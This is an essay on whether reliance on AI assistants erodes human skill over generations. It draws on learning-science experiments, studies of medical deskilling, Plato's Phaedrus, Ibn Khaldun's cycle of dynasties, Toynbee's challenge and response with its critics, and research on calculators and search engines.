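# Does AI Assistance Weaken Human Capability Over Generations?

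## How effort builds skill and what decline over generations would mean

People build much of their skill through effort, such as working through problems, fixing their own bad drafts, and making judgements while someone more experienced watches. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, code and solutions on request, can now do much of this work. People may become less capable as a result, and if they do, they may also have less to teach the next generation. Critics raised similar worries about writing and pocket calculators.

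Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a school experiment in which students whose chatbot would supply answers scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without one, but 17 percent lower in an exam taken without the chatbot. The practice scores measured what the student and the chatbot could do together, while the exam measured unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task once the tool is gone. *The generative paradox* (2026) makes the same distinction, between joint output and what people can still understand, challenge and repair when the help changes or stops.

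### Why practice scores mislead

Psychologists have distinguished performance from learning since the 1930s. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as temporary changes in what someone can do during practice or just after it, and learning as relatively permanent changes that carry over to new situations. Either can occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered a maze without food for ten days and kept making mistakes. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start. They had been learning the maze all along, but their performance hadn't shown it. The student with the chatbot does the opposite, performing better while learning little.

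Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain the gap with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily knowledge comes to mind now, and it depends heavily on recent exposure and cues in the surroundings. Storage strength is how firmly the knowledge is embedded among other things the person knows. Only retrieval strength affects current performance, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning. People gain more storage strength from working to recall something half-forgotten than from practising something still fresh in their minds, which adds little. Learners who go by how fluent they feel will therefore tend to choose the less effective way of studying.

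Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulty" for a difficulty that slows a learner now but improves what the learner retains later. Examples include spacing study sessions apart and mixing different kinds of problem. In an experiment that Bjork and Bjork cite, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids, either with the types of problem mixed together or with one type at a time. A week later, the students who had practiced mixed problems solved 63 percent of new problems, while those who had practiced one type at a time solved 20 percent. The desirable difficulty closest to the chatbot case is the generation effect, the long-term advantage of producing an answer over being shown it. An AI assistant that supplies full solutions on request removes the step in which the student would have produced an answer.

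Recalling material from memory is a difficulty of this kind, and psychologists call its deliberate use retrieval practice. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or about sea otters and four periods to learn it. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in three and spent the fourth writing down everything they could remember. The last group read it in one and spent the other three writing down what they remembered, with no feedback. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes, and the other half took it a week later.

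| What students did | Average number of readings | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week | Confidence about the week ahead (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Rereading looked like the best method after five minutes but was clearly the worst after a week, even though the students who reread had gone through the passage about four times as often as the group that mostly practised recall. The gap between 56 and 61 percent is small enough to be chance. The students who reread were also the most confident, so they would have picked the wrong method, as would a teacher who tested the class at the end of the lesson.

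This result concerns memory for a page of prose over one week, which is far from professional skill over a career. But the same reversal appears in motor skills and mathematics, so the warning about practice scores is well supported. Some research on AI has overlooked it. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point to a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools. Its stated subject was student learning, and it reported a large gain in academic performance, but Yan and colleagues think the figure mostly reflects success on the task at hand. If they are right, many encouraging results don't show what students can do alone.

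Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, takes the argument for effort further. In Kapur's method, called productive failure, students try to solve a problem before they have been taught how, usually fail, and then get the lesson. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a trial with 133 ninth-graders in a Singapore school. The pupils saw how many goals three footballers had scored in each of twenty seasons and had forty minutes to invent a formula for who was the most consistent. Groups produced six solutions on average, but none arrived at the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The teacher then explained it by comparing it with their attempts. Other classes had the same teacher and the same number of lessons, but got the explanation first. On a test the next day, the pupils who had failed first did better at understanding the concept and applying it to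 something new, and no worse at plain calculation.

The trial compared whole classes and did not assign pupils at random, so it is weak evidence on its own. Kapur and a colleague later pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried the problem first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and transfer than those who had the lesson first. With a difference of that size, the average student in the problem-first group would outscore about 64 percent of the lesson-first group. The benefit is moderate, and the estimate comes from a review co-written by Kapur, who invented the method.

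### When struggle does not help

Difficulty is useful only when it helps a person learn. Bjork and Bjork stress the word "desirable" and add that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the background to meet it. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, offers one explanation. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has very little room. A beginner facing an unfamiliar equation uses all of it to search for the next move and has none left to notice why the right move works, so the beginner can work hard for an hour and learn almost nothing.

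Cognitive load theory divides the demands of a task by source. Intrinsic load comes from how complex the material is relative to what the person already knows, and extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, as with a badly laid-out form. Earlier versions of the theory added germane load, the mental work that builds lasting knowledge. Good teaching cuts the extraneous load and keeps the work that builds knowledge. For beginners, this often means worked examples, which are full solutions to study step by step before trying a similar problem. As learners improve, the advantage of worked examples shrinks and can become a disadvantage. Once learners know a procedure, they gain more from using it than from reading it again. Researchers call this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

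Sweller's followers and Kapur's have argued for years over whether the lesson or the problem should come first, but their positions are closer than that argument suggests. Kapur's pupils struggled with a problem for forty minutes, using ideas they already had, before a teacher told them the answer. Kapur and Roll advise using problem-first teaching for three to five important concepts a semester. They find no advantage over direct teaching for routine procedures, and little evidence outside science and mathematics. For children in the second to fifth grades, the pooled results favoured teaching first.

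So a complete solution from a chatbot need not be harmful. It can serve as a worked example for a beginner, though its effect depends on what the beginner does next. In the Singapore classes that had the lesson first, pupils solved a similar problem themselves after every example. A student who copies the chatbot's solution and moves on misses that practice.

It is also not always obvious which effort a tool can safely remove. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how doctors reason with AI, Greengrass (2026) agrees that duplicated paperwork teaches nobody anything. But sorting relevant from irrelevant information and resuming a line of thought after an interruption also feel like burdens, and doctors need to be able to do both.

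### Offloading, deskilling and never-skilling

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to a tool or another person. The usual academic definition is slightly broader and covers any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of counting on one's fingers and tilting one's head to read rotated text. The term is neutral. Reminders can cut memory errors to a tenth or less in experiments, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, and few people would give up their calendar to train their memory.

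The drawback of offloading appears when people later need what they offloaded. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had 172 people copy patterns and made it harder for some of them to offload the remembering. Those people offloaded less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise memory test afterwards. The rereading experiment showed the same trade-off between immediate performance and later memory.

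In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, medical educators Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) name three things that may happen when offloading becomes a habit. "Deskilling" is the loss of skills a doctor once had, "never-skilling" is the failure to develop essential ones, and "mis-skilling" is the learning of bad habits from a tool's errors. A radiologist with twenty years of experience who stops reading scans unaided risks deskilling through lack of practice. A trainee who has had AI readings from the first week risks never-skilling, because the tool did the work that would have taught her.

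For decline over generations, never-skilling is more serious than deskilling. According to Bjork and Bjork, a skill that was once well learned comes back faster than it was first acquired, so a rusty expert can probably recover much of it with practice. Someone who never learned the skill cannot recover it this way or teach it to others. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025), which calls the trainee's problem "upskilling inhibition", warns of a whole generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI. This forecast assumes that most trainees would use the tools in the harmful way and that hospitals would not change their training in response.

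### From one person's loss to a society's

"Human capability" can mean a person's unassisted performance, the average skill of a cohort (people born, or entering a profession, at about the same time), or what a society can do with the tools it has. One can fall while another stays the same or rises. If AI tutoring helps half of a cohort and copying answers sets back the other half by the same amount, many people are worse off but the average is unchanged. Or suppose junior doctors read scans worse than their predecessors did when working alone, but better when they have AI. The cohort's skill has fallen, but patients are better served as long as the system works and somebody can tell when it is wrong. A society can also lose an ability while average skill stays the same, if the few people who have it die without teaching it to anyone, as has happened with some techniques in small societies.

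A loss of skill can happen once or compound over generations. Suppose AI use lowers a cohort's skill by 5 percent. If every later cohort learns from the same books, to the same standards, and with the same use of AI, each ends up at 95 percent of the original level. But if each cohort learns from the one before and loses 5 percent of what that cohort had, the second cohort is at about 90 percent of the original level, the fifth at 77 and the tenth at 60. A student's yearly habits could be identical in both cases. The outcomes differ because of transmission, the passing of knowledge and skill from one cohort to the next, which passes on the loss only in the second case.

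After one generation both versions stand at 95 percent. No experiment on a single cohort, however large or careful, can tell them apart.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. To test a claim about a person's unassisted performance, researchers need a comparison group and a test without the tool, preferably after a delay. Such studies have had mixed results. In contrast to the opening case, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time and were still ahead on an unassisted test a week later.

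Testing a claim about cohorts requires giving successive intakes of students the same supervised test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are much harder to paste. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds that a college student would answer a word problem correctly under supervision fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent of students used to get a problem right, a fall of that size would leave about 53 percent getting it right. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of a 2 to 44 percent fall in the odds, and the records do not show which students used AI.

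The decline in the ALEKS data grows from quarter to quarter, more likely because more students took up chatbots over time than because the decline compounds. Nothing in the data suggests compounding, and these students did not learn from one another. If adoption is the cause, the decline will stop when students stop taking up chatbots.

Claims about what a society can do should be tested by how well people perform with the tools in use, including on days when the tools fail or give wrong answers. The claim that skill loss compounds over generations requires the most evidence. Researchers would have to follow at least three successive cohorts, hold AI use roughly constant, and show that the weaker skill of one cohort made the next one weaker. Yan and colleagues noted that even the long-term effects on individual learners remain to be examined. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and a human generation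 lasts 25 years or more, so no study of chatbots has yet followed people for a generation. For now, arguments about whether the loss will compound have to rely on theory and the effects of earlier tools.

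## Plato, Ibn Khaldun and Toynbee on ease and decline

People have worried for at least 2,400 years that a tool would weaken its users. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth invented writing and offered it to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of how an invention will affect its users. He says people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and become forgetful. They will also read widely without being taught, and so will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

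Thamus was describing cognitive offloading, and the pattern-copying experiment showed that he was right about its direct harm to memory. He also had a point about false confidence, which misled the students who only reread their passage.

In Plato's Phaedrus, King Thamus objects that writing will weaken memory, but he overlooks what people would gain from it. People who can write can check a long calculation line by line, compare two accounts of the same war, and build on the work of someone who died before they were born. Unassisted memory may well have declined, at least among people who had once trained themselves to recite, but societies became able to do far more. Plato must have seen some of these benefits, since he wrote the complaint down, and his Socrates allows that a person may write to store up reminders for old age.

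The complaint that writing makes people seem wise without being wise applies easily to chatbots, but the complaint that texts cannot answer questions does not, because chatbots can. The story is about the people who take up writing, though, and it gives no reason why their grandchildren should be worse off than they were. The classic source for an argument about generations is Ibn Khaldun's *Muqaddimah*, written in fourteenth-century North Africa.

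### Ibn Khaldun on the fading of solidarity

Ibn Khaldun, a judge and diplomat born in Tunis, had served several North African and Spanish courts and watched some of them collapse. In 1377 he wrote the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to a history of the world, to explain why dynasties rise and fall. Its central idea is *asabiyya*, usually translated as "group feeling" or "solidarity". It means people's readiness to fight and make sacrifices for one another, and it is strongest among kin.

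The cycle starts in the desert or the mountains, where people have no walls or garrisons to protect them. They have to defend themselves alongside their relatives, so they grow up brave and loyal to the group. A group with enough solidarity can defeat a rich, settled dynasty whose own solidarity has faded, and take its cities. The conquerors then settle down, and over about three generations they lose their courage and solidarity.

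In Ibn Khaldun's account, the first generation of a dynasty keeps its desert habits. Its members live roughly, share the glory of ruling, and frighten their enemies. The second generation grows up in comfort. One man keeps the glory and his relatives learn to obey, but they knew the founders and remember some of the old ways. The third has forgotten desert life entirely. Its members have lost the habit of defending themselves and the solidarity that would have made them do it, so the ruler has to hire outsiders to fight. Ibn Khaldun allows forty years for a generation, based on the Israelites' forty years in the wilderness, so a dynasty lasts about 120 years.

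At the same time, the dynasty runs short of money. When it is young, its tastes are simple and it can live on light taxes. As luxury becomes normal, the court and the hired army cost more, and the ruler raises taxes until farmers and merchants see little point in working. Revenue falls when the dynasty needs it most, and a new group with strong solidarity arrives from the desert.

Ibn Khaldun's separate account of how a family loses its standing is more closely related to skill. In it, the decline compounds over four generations. The man who builds the family's reputation knows what the work required. His son learns from him directly but falls a little short, because hearing how something is done is not as good as having done it. The grandson can only copy tradition. The great-grandson believes his birth entitles him to respect, makes no effort, and loses the family's standing.

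Ibn Khaldun's timetable fits the dynasties he knew best. The Almohads, a movement of Berber tribes from the Atlas mountains, took Marrakesh in 1147 and lost it in 1269, after 122 years. The Ottoman dynasty does not fit, since it lasted about six centuries. The Ottomans filled much of their army and administration with slaves they had recruited and trained, so for a long time those posts did not depend on what a comfortable father had passed on to his son. A dynasty can outlast the timetable despite its luxury if it has another way of producing capable people.

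In the *Muqaddimah*, Ibn Khaldun describes crafts and sciences flourishing in large, rich cities, which have enough customers to support specialists and enough teachers to train their successors. He did not think settled life makes people stupid, but he did think city people lose solidarity and the ability to defend themselves when they leave their defence to walls and paid soldiers. If their experience is a precedent for AI, people would lose the particular abilities that AI exercises for them, while other abilities improve.

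### Toynbee's theory of challenge and response

The best-known modern theory of ease and decline comes from the British historian Arnold Toynbee's *A Study of History*, published in twelve volumes between 1934 and 1961. Toynbee compared twenty-one civilizations and asked why they had arisen when most societies stayed small and simple. He argued that civilizations arise and grow by meeting difficulties that are neither too mild nor too severe, a theory known as challenge and response. He rejected both race as an explanation and the idea that civilizations begin where life is easy.

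Egypt is Toynbee's fullest example. During the last Ice Age, rain fell regularly on what is now the Sahara, and hunters lived there on open grassland. When the ice retreated north, the rain belt moved with it and the grassland began to dry out. Toynbee sorts the inhabitants by how they responded. Some changed neither their home nor their way of life, and died out. Others stayed but took up herding and became the nomads of the steppe. A third group followed the rain north into Europe and had to cope with cold winters. A fourth went south into the tropics, where they could go on living as before, and he claims that their descendants on the Upper Nile were still doing so in his day.

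The remaining group changed both where and how they lived. They went down into the valley of the lower Nile, then a reed swamp full of crocodiles and hippopotamuses, and over many generations turned it into fields with ditches and embankments. To show how bad the valley had been, Toynbee quotes a 1904 description of the Sudd, a vast marsh further up the river where travellers hardly ever saw a sign of human life. He argues that Egyptian civilization made the valley fertile, and that modern visitors who admire it mistake this result for the cause.

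Toynbee names five kinds of stimulus, two from the physical surroundings and three from other people.

| Stimulus | What Toynbee claims |
|---|---|
| Hard country | Athens, on thin and stony soil, outshone neighbouring Boeotia, which had deep soil and good ploughland |
| New ground | Settlers on unfamiliar land achieve more than those who stay on land their predecessors have tamed, especially if they crossed a sea to get there |
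| Blows | A sudden, crushing defeat pushes the loser to put its house in order |
| Pressures | A people on an exposed frontier outdoes its sheltered neighbours, as Austria, facing the Ottomans, outdid Bavaria |
| Penalizations | A group that is shut out of some occupations excels in those left open, as freed slaves did in Rome |

More hardship does not always produce more achievement. To find the limit, Toynbee compares three cases at a time. In one comparison, Norse settlers left Norway for Iceland, a bleaker country, and produced the best literature and politics of the Scandinavian world there. Others went on to Greenland, which was harsher still, and their colony failed after struggling for almost five hundred years. Toynbee considers Iceland, the middle case, the optimum. But Greenland was also more remote than Iceland, and these three cases alone cannot separate the effect of isolation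 from the effect of cold.

Toynbee thinks a civilization grows when its answer to one challenge creates another, which it also meets. As people master their physical surroundings, the challenges become less material and more about how they live together, a shift he calls "etherialization". A small creative minority finds the new answers, and everyone else follows by imitation, which he compares to military drill. He thinks most members of a growing civilization are no more creative than the members of a society that never changes.

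A civilization breaks down when its creative minority stops finding answers. The minority then holds on to its position by force, the majority stops following willingly, and the society splits. Toynbee thinks success often causes this failure, because a group that has solved one problem tends to "rest on its oars", or to worship the institution or technique that worked last time. He thinks the loss of technical skill follows breakdown rather than causing it. The Romans' successors let the roads decay, and the people of Mesopotamia let the irrigation canals silt up, only after their societies had broken down for other reasons.

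Toynbee's best-known sentence on the subject is "ease is inimical to civilization", but his evidence for it is much weaker than the Egyptian story. He cites Hannibal's army, which was supposedly never the same after a comfortable winter in the Italian city of Capua, and the enchantresses who tempted Odysseus. His one example of a people who had always had an easy life is a Victorian traveller's description of villagers in Nyasaland, now Malawi, who did not need to work because nature provided everything. But in the same passage the villagers hide in the forest in terror of slave raiders, which is severe pressure by Toynbee's own theory.

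### The critics and Toynbee's replies

The book made Toynbee famous, and other historians attacked it for the next two decades. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl debated him on BBC radio in January 1948, as Ensel describes in *Debating Toynbee after the Holocaust*. Geyl's main complaint was that Toynbee called his work empirical but picked the cases that suited his argument, and that someone equally learned could have picked others and argued the reverse. A reviewer in The Spectator (1956) similarly wrote that in a later book, Toynbee's way of collecting scraps of evidence allowed him to "prove" anything.

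Critics also objected that Toynbee identifies a challenge only by its outcome, calling a society's difficulties a stimulus if it flourished and too great or too small if it failed. His own examples support this objection. He first offers Venice, Holland and Switzerland as places where very hard ground produced very high achievement. A page later, to explain why such extreme conditions did no harm, he says that the Venetian lagoon and the Dutch dikes protected people from invasion, so the hard ground was really a relief. For early China he lists marsh, floods and extremes of heat and cold, concedes that nobody can determine the precise challenge, and still counts China among the civilizations he has explained. For Babylonia, which grew up on land that earlier people had already tamed, he names the collapse of its predecessor as the challenge.

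No single failure could show Toynbee's theory to be wrong either. The expansion of Greek and Roman civilization overwhelmed the Celts, but he does not conclude that the challenge was excessive, because the Germanic peoples later withstood it. He says outright that a failed response proves nothing. His reason, which may be true, is that almost every challenge has defeated many people before somebody met it.

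Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian-born sociologist at Harvard, objected to Toynbee's use of civilizations as the unit of study. According to P2P Foundation's *Pattern of the Past*, his chief argument was that Toynbee treats a civilization as an integrated system when much of it is a "congeries", a heap of things that happen to be found together. If Sorokin was right, the question of whether a whole civilization responded to a challenge may have no single answer, because some parts may have responded while others didn't.

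The harshest attack came in 1957 from Hugh Trevor-Roper, the newly appointed Regius Professor of Modern History at Oxford, who called Toynbee's work "untrue, illogical and dogmatic". Much of his essay mocked Toynbee as the prophet of a new religion, as Hale shows in *H R Trevor-Roper vs. Arnold Toynbee* (2005), but it also raised an objection that matters for any theory of decline. Toynbee dated the decline of the West from the Renaissance, and Trevor-Roper could not see how anyone could call the following centuries dark when they brought modern science and the gradual conquest of famine and disease. Toynbee could do so because he did not measure growth by technique or power. His "decline" is largely spiritual and social, so a civilization could be declining in his sense while its people became more capable in every sense a teacher or employer would recognize.

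Toynbee had answers to some of these criticisms. Against the charge of determinism, he could point to his chapter on the "unpredictable factor", which compares a challenge to a battle. Even someone who knew everything about both armies could not foresee the result, because it depends on how people react at the time. This answers the charge, but it also means that no one can use his theory to make a testable prediction. His comparisons in threes were his answer to the problem of judging a challenge by its outcome, since they at least rank the difficulties of Norway, Iceland and Greenland by something other than who succeeded. He could have replied to Sorokin that he never thought of a society as an organism, only as a set of relations between individuals.

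Toynbee's four volumes of 1954 did not mention Geyl, according to Partisan Review (1955). The last volume, *Reconsiderations* (1961), tried to answer the critics at length, and Time's *Toynbee Revisited* called it "an astonishing admission of error". A reviewer in The Spectator (1961) counted twenty-nine civilizations in the new list, only eight of which had been in the original. Some of the changes were only changes of name, but Sorokin could fairly have taken the rest as support for his view. Civilizations are hard to use as data when the list of them changes this much.

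Partisan Review (1948) called Toynbee's idea of challenge and response "a partial psychological truth", and that more modest claim survives. Hardship sometimes brings out the best in a group and sometimes crushes it. To learn which happens more often, researchers need to identify hardships without looking at the outcomes, and to count the failures.

### Testing the theory with data

*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) examines such a difficulty in southern Iraq, home of the Sumerians, Toynbee's second example. Around 2850 BC, heavy rain far upstream, in what are now Turkey and Syria, caused the river to break its banks and take a new course, probably within weeks. Farmers along the old bed lost the water their fields depended on, while farmers elsewhere kept theirs. Heldring writes on the blog Broadstreet that farmers who lost their water could either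 move or organize and build a canal back to it.

The researchers divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and used archaeological surveys to record what stood in each square during five periods between 3900 and 2700 BC. They then compared squares beside the abandoned stretch of river with squares whose access to water had not changed, before and after the shift. The two groups had been developing in parallel before the river moved. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 6 percent. This increase came entirely from new states forming, not old ones expanding. The chance that a square had a canal rose by 12 points, and the chance that the nearest city built a defensive wall rose by 11. Written records of tribute became about twice as likely.

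Allen and colleagues designed the study to distinguish between two theories of government, neither of them Toynbee's. They found that states appeared where the river had moved away, as expected if people create states to solve a problem that no family can solve alone. If rulers created states to extract wealth, states should have appeared where farmland was still productive and could be taxed. The finding is the best evidence there is for the first step of Toynbee's theory, that a physical blow can bring about a collective response. The river moved for reasons unrelated to the people beside it, so nobody had to infer the challenge from its outcome.

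The details fit Toynbee less well. Allen and colleagues found the effect only where many people already lived and the land suited canals, and it was stronger where irrigation promised large gains and water was easier to reach. People built states where they stood to gain from cooperating, and elsewhere they probably left. Economic incentives can explain this without Toynbee's idea of stimulus. He also got the order of events in Sumer wrong. He imagined pioneers draining a swamp, but in the newer account people had lived well in the marshes on fish, shellfish and waterfowl, the marshes dried up after about 3500 BC, and people then needed government because they had too little water.

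In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to test whether the same pattern holds across the world. They studied 373 societies from 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. For each century, they asked which conditions predicted that a society would later become larger, more hierarchical and more elaborately governed. They tried 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. Some came from functional theories, in which states grow because they provide things people need, such as irrigation and markets. Others came from conflict theories, in which states grow out of class struggle or war.

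Agriculture and military technology predicted all three measures. The agricultural predictors were how productive farming was and how long a region had practised it. The main military predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Irrigation and public works did not consistently predict growth. The result supports one of Toynbee's five stimuli, pressure from armed neighbours, which does go with larger and more complex states. But productive farming also goes with such states, which is hard to reconcile with another of his stimuli, the claim that hard country does more than easy country to develop a society.

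Irrigation mattered in Iraq but not in the global data, and both findings can be right. Allen and colleagues studied how some of the first states formed in one dry plain. Turchin and colleagues mostly measured how far societies grew over the following millennia, when horsemen with iron weapons were a more common danger than rivers changing course.

The war result doesn't show that hardship strengthens people. In the conflict theories that Turchin and colleagues tested, war favours large, well-organized states partly because it removes the others. A historian who looks only at the survivors will see that they had hard lives and were strong, but the hard lives may not have made them strong. Even if they did, we can't infer from the survivors what happened to everyone else.

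A third study, *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (*Nature*, 2024), examined whether people get better at coping with repeated trouble. The archaeologist Philip Riris and colleagues collected radiocarbon dates from sixteen regions, covering up to 30,000 years, and used the number of dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population size. For each downturn, they measured how far the population fell and how well it recovered. Populations that had been through more frequent downturns were better at resisting and recovering from later ones. Farming and herding societies suffered more downturns but were also more resilient overall.

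The study tests Toynbee's account of growth as a series of challenges, and its results support only part of it. Practice at surviving bad times did seem to help, as his account suggests. But he also thought that a group that had met one challenge would probably fail the next, and these populations tended to do the opposite. Radiocarbon dates can show that a population recovered, but not how. People may have remembered what their grandparents did in a famine, stored more grain, or kept better relations with their neighbours, and none of these requires individuals to have become more able.

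No one has tested the rest of the theory in this way. The creative minority and the failure of imitation are hard to measure from the ruins of a city. Testing for an optimum level of difficulty would require many cases at each level, with the difficulty measured beforehand.

### From societies to individual minds

Even if every test had supported Toynbee, that would not show that a person needs mental effort. When the farmers in Iraq faced losing their fields, they organized, but nobody knows whether any of them became better at thinking. A society can handle a drought well by leaving the problem to a few engineers, and hard work by everyone may not be enough. The case for individual effort rests on the experiments on desirable difficulties, which do not depend on the history of Sumer.

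Successful responses also tend to remove effort. The Egyptians responded to the swamp by building ditches and embankments, which made life easier for their descendants for thousands of years. If such comfort destroyed a people's abilities within a few generations, Egyptian civilization should have been very short. Toynbee allows for this in his idea of etherialization, in which people who have overcome a material obstacle are free to take on a different kind of problem. On this view, a machine that does tedious work is a good response, and it does harm only if nobody moves on to something harder.

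Toynbee's idea of a creative minority also makes him harder to use against AI. If a few people produce all the growth and the rest copy them, it matters little to the civilization whether most students write their own essays, as long as the few still learn to do original work. Toynbee did worry that leaders could catch the mechanical habits of their followers, and that worry applies to AI more directly than his remarks about ease. His clearest case of skill fading over generations is Easter Island, which was a hard place to live. He thought its people had forgotten how to carve their statues and cross the ocean after the sea cut them off from other islands, and isolated populations can lose techniques without being comfortable.

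Defenders of AI can argue that AI is itself a challenge in Toynbee's sense. He did not limit challenges to deserts and invaders. In 1939 he wrote that the modern West faced the challenge of creating a political world order, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Study of History*. The West had created that challenge itself. He also devoted a chapter to what happens when a new force, such as industry or democracy, meets institutions designed for something else. The institution may adapt. If it doesn't, either a revolution breaks it, or it survives and turns the new force to bad ends, which Toynbee calls an "enormity". A university would be adapting if it redesigned its courses so that students still had to think, and would be closer to the enormity if it went on awarding degrees for essays that chatbots wrote.

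Toynbee's theory of challenge and response is more useful here than the slogan about ease, because it focuses on how schools and professions respond. The theory doesn't guarantee that they will respond well, and we can use it to judge whether a challenge was too severe only after the response has succeeded or failed.

AI may also differ from a drought by weakening the abilities people need to respond to it. When the river moved, the farmers could still dig and bargain with their neighbours, but AI could weaken the judgement of the people who would have to redesign the schools. Ibn Khaldun's third generation had lost an ability it needed in this way, and its members did not discover that they could no longer fight until the enemy had arrived. Whether AI users are heading the same way depends on how much skill people lose when a tool takes over part of their work, and the history of civilizations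 is not detailed enough to show that.

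## What calculators, search engines and satellite navigation did to skill

Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation have been in common use long enough for researchers to measure what people lose when a machine takes over part of a task. Pocket calculators spread in the 1970s, search engines around 2000, and satellite navigation over the following decade. Critics of each made a version of the complaint that Plato's King Thamus had made about writing.

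### Calculators

By about 1980, 75 percent of American 9-year-olds and 85 percent of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use someone else's, according to national survey data in *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981). People argued for decades about what this would do to arithmetic. In *The Calculator Question*, Cavanagh (2008) writes that one side saw calculators as "crutches" that stop pupils mastering the basic steps. The other side thought calculators would spare pupils tedious steps they already knew and leave more time for challenging mathematics.

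Researchers have tested the effects of calculators in dozens of classroom experiments. Typically, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons, others did not, and all the pupils took a test before and after. The results depend heavily on whether pupils could use a calculator in the final test, since only a test without one measures unassisted performance. An early review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, found that calculators improved computation, especially when pupils also had them in the test, but showed little sign of improving understanding.

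In 1986 the education researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies covering kindergarten through high school. In every grade but the fourth, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became somewhat better at both routine exercises and problem solving with pencil and paper than pupils who had not used them. The advantage was much larger when the test allowed calculators. The calculator groups also liked mathematics more and had more confidence in their ability. In fourth grade, when pupils are about nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

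Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 studies, many of them about graphing calculators. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests improved at computation, understanding concepts and solving problems. Pupils who had them in lessons but not in tests got better at choosing a method for a problem, while their computation and understanding of concepts did not change. Ellington found no skill that calculators had harmed, but found little research on the youngest pupils and asked for more work on how well skills last after the lessons end.

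A 2018 British review reached much the same conclusion. According to Robertson's report on it in the newspaper Schools Week, calculators do not hinder arithmetic, and they help when teachers build them into lessons and assessment.

The fear about calculators was mostly wrong, at least for the way schools used them. The experiments show that adding a calculator to ordinary teaching does little harm. Because almost all these pupils were still learning arithmetic by hand, the results cannot show what would happen if a calculator replaced the teaching. The experiments also compared classes over weeks or months, when most children in the comparison classes could use a calculator at home. They did not test whether adults who grew up with calculators are worse at long division than their grandparents were.

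### Search engines and saved files

Search engines shifted the worry from procedures to knowledge. Benjamin Storm, a memory psychologist, told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to Google retrieve information from their own memories less often, and so lose the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". His argument follows from research on retrieval practice.

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. In one, people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half the people believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed it would erase everything. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled about 30 percent of them, and those who expected them to be saved recalled about 20 percent. Asking people to remember the statements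 made no difference. In another experiment, people saved each statement in one of several folders, and they were better at recalling the folder than the statement. There were only six folders, with names such as "Facts" and "Data", which makes this result less surprising.

Sparrow and colleagues saw the computer as a partner in what Wegner called transactive memory, in which couples and coworkers divide up what each has to remember. But nobody in the saving experiment searched the web. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that people might have forgotten just as much after writing the trivia in a notebook or telling it to a friend. On that reading, the experiment is about cognitive offloading in general, and the harm is to memory for the saved items. The experiment gives no evidence that anyone's capacity to remember had shrunk.

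Another experiment in the 2011 paper tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", as if the words had distracted them. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with a much larger sample, as part of a project to replicate 21 social science experiments, and found no significant effect.

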